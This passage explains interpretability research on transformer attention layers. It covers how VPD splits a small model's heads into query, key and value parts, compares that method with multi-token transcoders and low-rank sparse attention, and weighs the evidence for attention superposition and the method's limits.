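A third behavior involves fewer heads. Query part 308 responds to linking verbs, but it usually affects the output only when a word such as "it" or "there" came earlier, as in "it is" or "there seems", because it needs a matching key part. Key part 218 responds to "it", and key part 485 responds mainly to "there", with some response to "here" and "it". These pairs act mostly in head 1.3 and less in head 1.5. They are not very selective, so a verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

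### How the parts work together to close a bracket

Tracing one prediction helps show what these behaviors are for. Given an opening angle bracket followed by "u, v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with probability 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues found a 158-part circuit for this prediction.

In layer 1, the only query part at "v" is 316, and the key parts at the opening bracket include 329 and 119. So the layer attends to the bracket partly because it is recent and partly because it is a boundary. Eight value parts then move information about the bracket, some for angle brackets specifically and others for brackets or delimiters in general. Removing the layer's attention output parts at "v" lowers the probability of the closing bracket to 0.015.

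Layer 2 attends to the opening bracket again, with a more specific query. Information from layer 1 helps activate query parts that match opening brackets. When the researchers removed layer 2's attention output parts at "v", the model still predicted a closing bracket, but no longer the correct type. The probability of the closing angle bracket fell to 0.02, while that of a closing round bracket rose from 0.079 to 0.279.

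A circuit diagram made of heads could show head 1.1 as a previous token head that carries the bracket forward. It wouldn't show that two attention behaviors contribute, or that they share the same query.

### Two other ways to split attention

VPD divides the model's own weights. Two earlier methods train a substitute for the attention layer and study that.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn and colleagues describe multi-token transcoders. Each learned feature reads one number from an earlier token, moves it, and writes one direction at the later token. To decide where the number goes, the feature mixes the attention patterns of the original heads:

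$$\text{output}_i = \sum_f d_f \sum_j \Big(\sum_h \lambda_{fh}\, a^{(h)}_{ij}\Big) z_f(j)$$

Here $z_f(j)$ is the feature's activation at token $j$, $d_f$ is the direction it writes, and $\lambda_{fh}$ is its weight on head $h$. The researchers trained 100,000 such features on an 18-layer model. One attends to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Many induction features had almost identical head weights, mainly on heads already known to do induction. The method takes the original attention patterns as given, so it can't explain how the heads formed them.

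Low-rank sparse attention, which He and colleagues used to find separate small heads for succession and abbreviations, learns new attention patterns. It trains about 6,000 one-direction heads for each 12-head layer of Pythia-160M, with 64 active at any token. Groups of 64 heads share a full-sized QK circuit, because performance dropped when the researchers made that circuit narrower than in the original model. The small heads therefore aren't independent in where they attend.

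In Llama 3.1 8B, small heads of this kind each handle part of an arithmetic problem. For "36+62=", three of them carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

An earlier proposal, *Gated Attention Blocks*, assigned each function to its own head but had only toy models to show for it.

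### Functions that need many directions

Luger and colleagues object that methods like these can divide too finely. An induction head copies whatever token it finds, which requires moving information along many directions. A unit that writes only one direction can't do this alone, so the decomposition has to represent induction as many units, even though the head may be doing a single thing.

The small heads in Pythia-160M include one for induction on "you", one for "ve", one for last names and one for abbreviations. A researcher who counted these as separate functions would conclude that an induction head is highly polysemantic. The same difficulty arose in the survey of GPT-2 small, where each SAE feature also writes a single direction.

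Grouping the units afterwards might help, but nobody knows how large the groups should be. Jermyn and colleagues grouped their features by head weights and found a smooth range of group sizes. They had expected two populations, with small groups for simple word associations and large ones for copying.

VPD's parts are also rank-one, so the objection applies to its 226 value parts. The objection is weaker for previous-token attention, because one query–key pair directs the whole behavior, whatever the value parts carry. Bushnaq and colleagues also developed a method for clustering parts into larger components, but they rarely used it. The method groups only parts that matter at the same token. The query and key parts of an induction head may never matter at the same token, so the method could fail to join them.

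The pairing of parts may also explain why VPD has had more success with attention patterns than Jermyn and colleagues did. They used rank-one features in which each query feature could match only one key feature, and they couldn't rebuild the patterns accurately with a reasonable number of features. In VPD, any query part can interact with any key part, as query part 316 does with key parts 329 and 119. But the models and training methods also differ, so this explanation is only a guess.

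### Is there attention superposition in real models?

The results from layer 1 clearly show functions spread across heads, and each head involved serves more than one function. But attention superposition also requires more functions than heads, and Bushnaq and colleagues described only three behaviors in a layer of six heads, so the results don't establish it. The researchers say that others use the term for any computation spread across heads, but they reserve it for the stricter case, "which might not happen in general".

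The 720 query–key pairs don't show that the layer has more than six functions, because neither pairs nor parts are the same thing as functions. Key parts 218 and 485 have overlapping functions, and some other parts matter only at the very start of a text. The same problem arose in toy models, where what looked like many word patterns turned out to need only two heads.

He and colleagues argue more directly that superposition occurs. They cite successor heads, which don't require superposition, and the survey of GPT-2 small. They say the survey failed to interpret more than 90% of heads, but its figure was for heads that seemed to have several unrelated roles. Their finding that about half of their small heads drew on two or more original heads, including a quarter that drew on three or more, is more relevant.

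These shares depend on a strict threshold. A small head counts as coming from a single original head only if that head supplies more than 90% of it, so a small head that gets 85% from one original head counts as spread over at least two. The small head for "you" is more clearly spread, since it comes almost equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7. But both are induction heads, so they may be sharing one function, and not because the layer has too few heads for its functions.

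The strongest statistical evidence comes from Jermyn and colleagues. They trained a version of the multi-token transcoder in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same accuracy, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features as the original, and its features more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. They also trained SAEs on the value vectors of two layers with clear induction heads. One SAE for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs. These results made them "more confident" of superposition across both heads and layers.

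This shows that describing attention one head at a time is inefficient. It is weaker evidence of superposition in the strict sense, because a layer where five heads share previous-token attention should give a similar result. A feature that can mix all the heads' patterns also has more freedom to fit the data than one limited to a single head.

Luger and colleagues, including Jermyn, still had no confirmed example a year later. This is compatible with the earlier position because they set a higher standard. They wanted a specific behavior that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. They would also find it convincing to see a function hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when strongly active.

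Previous-token attention in the 67-million-parameter model fits neither description, since a researcher would recognize it from head 1.1 alone. The boundary behavior is a better candidate because nearly every head contributes to it and none is known for it.

The best evidence for superposition across attention heads would be interference. Superposition should cause errors when the model needs several of the overlapping functions at once, just as it causes errors when features share dimensions. None of these studies of trained models measures such errors in attention. So far, there is good evidence that attention layers distribute functions across heads, but only suggestive evidence that they do so because they have too few heads.

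### How far to trust the parts

Bushnaq and colleagues checked how well the model predicts text when it runs on the parts alone. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model predicted text equally well.

| Parts in the model | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
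| Unimportant parts scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The parts therefore account for almost everything in the weights, but any explanation based only on the few that VPD selects at each token describes a somewhat worse model than the original.

Removing some combinations of the parts marked unimportant still damages the model's predictions. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, and the predictions were useless. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an optimizer can exploit tiny effects that never matter in normal use, but they say they don't know how much robustness is enough.

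Size is another limitation. The model has four layers, far fewer than a frontier model, although the post announcing the work describes the approach as "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. Based on its listed dimensions, the network that estimates importances has about 400 million parameters in its transformer layers alone, six times as many as the model it helps to explain.

Splitting layer 1's six heads produced 386 attention parts, and someone still has to work out what each one does. The researchers examined only a few of them closely. Spending two minutes on each of the model's 10,000 parts would take about 330 hours, not counting the time needed to study how they interact. Language models can label the parts, but the automatic labels did not show that two of layer 1's query parts respond mainly to the tokens just after the start of a text.

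It is harder to tell whether the parts exist in the model or the method creates them. Unlike the substitutes in multi-token transcoders and low-rank sparse attention, the parts add up to the original weights. This is some evidence that they exist in the model, as is the stable number of parts.

Bushnaq and colleagues also provide some causal evidence. They chose an MLP part that responds to the first character of text emoticons and changed the direction it writes, so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, with limited side effects elsewhere. But they picked the example because it looked easy, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did better.

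A different penalty might have produced different parts, and the researchers say they have no principled measure of how simple a part is. In a comment on the announcement, one of them says VPD would have trouble separating circuits that the model uses at every position of every prompt. The model uses query part 316 and key part 329 almost that widely. They look like one mechanism for attending to recent tokens, but VPD might have merged two such mechanisms if the model always used them together.

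Some parts still seem to have several roles. In the "princess" circuit, femaleness passes through a part of the first MLP layer that responds to women's names and text about women. It also responds in various other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones, and the researchers describe it as apparently polysemantic.
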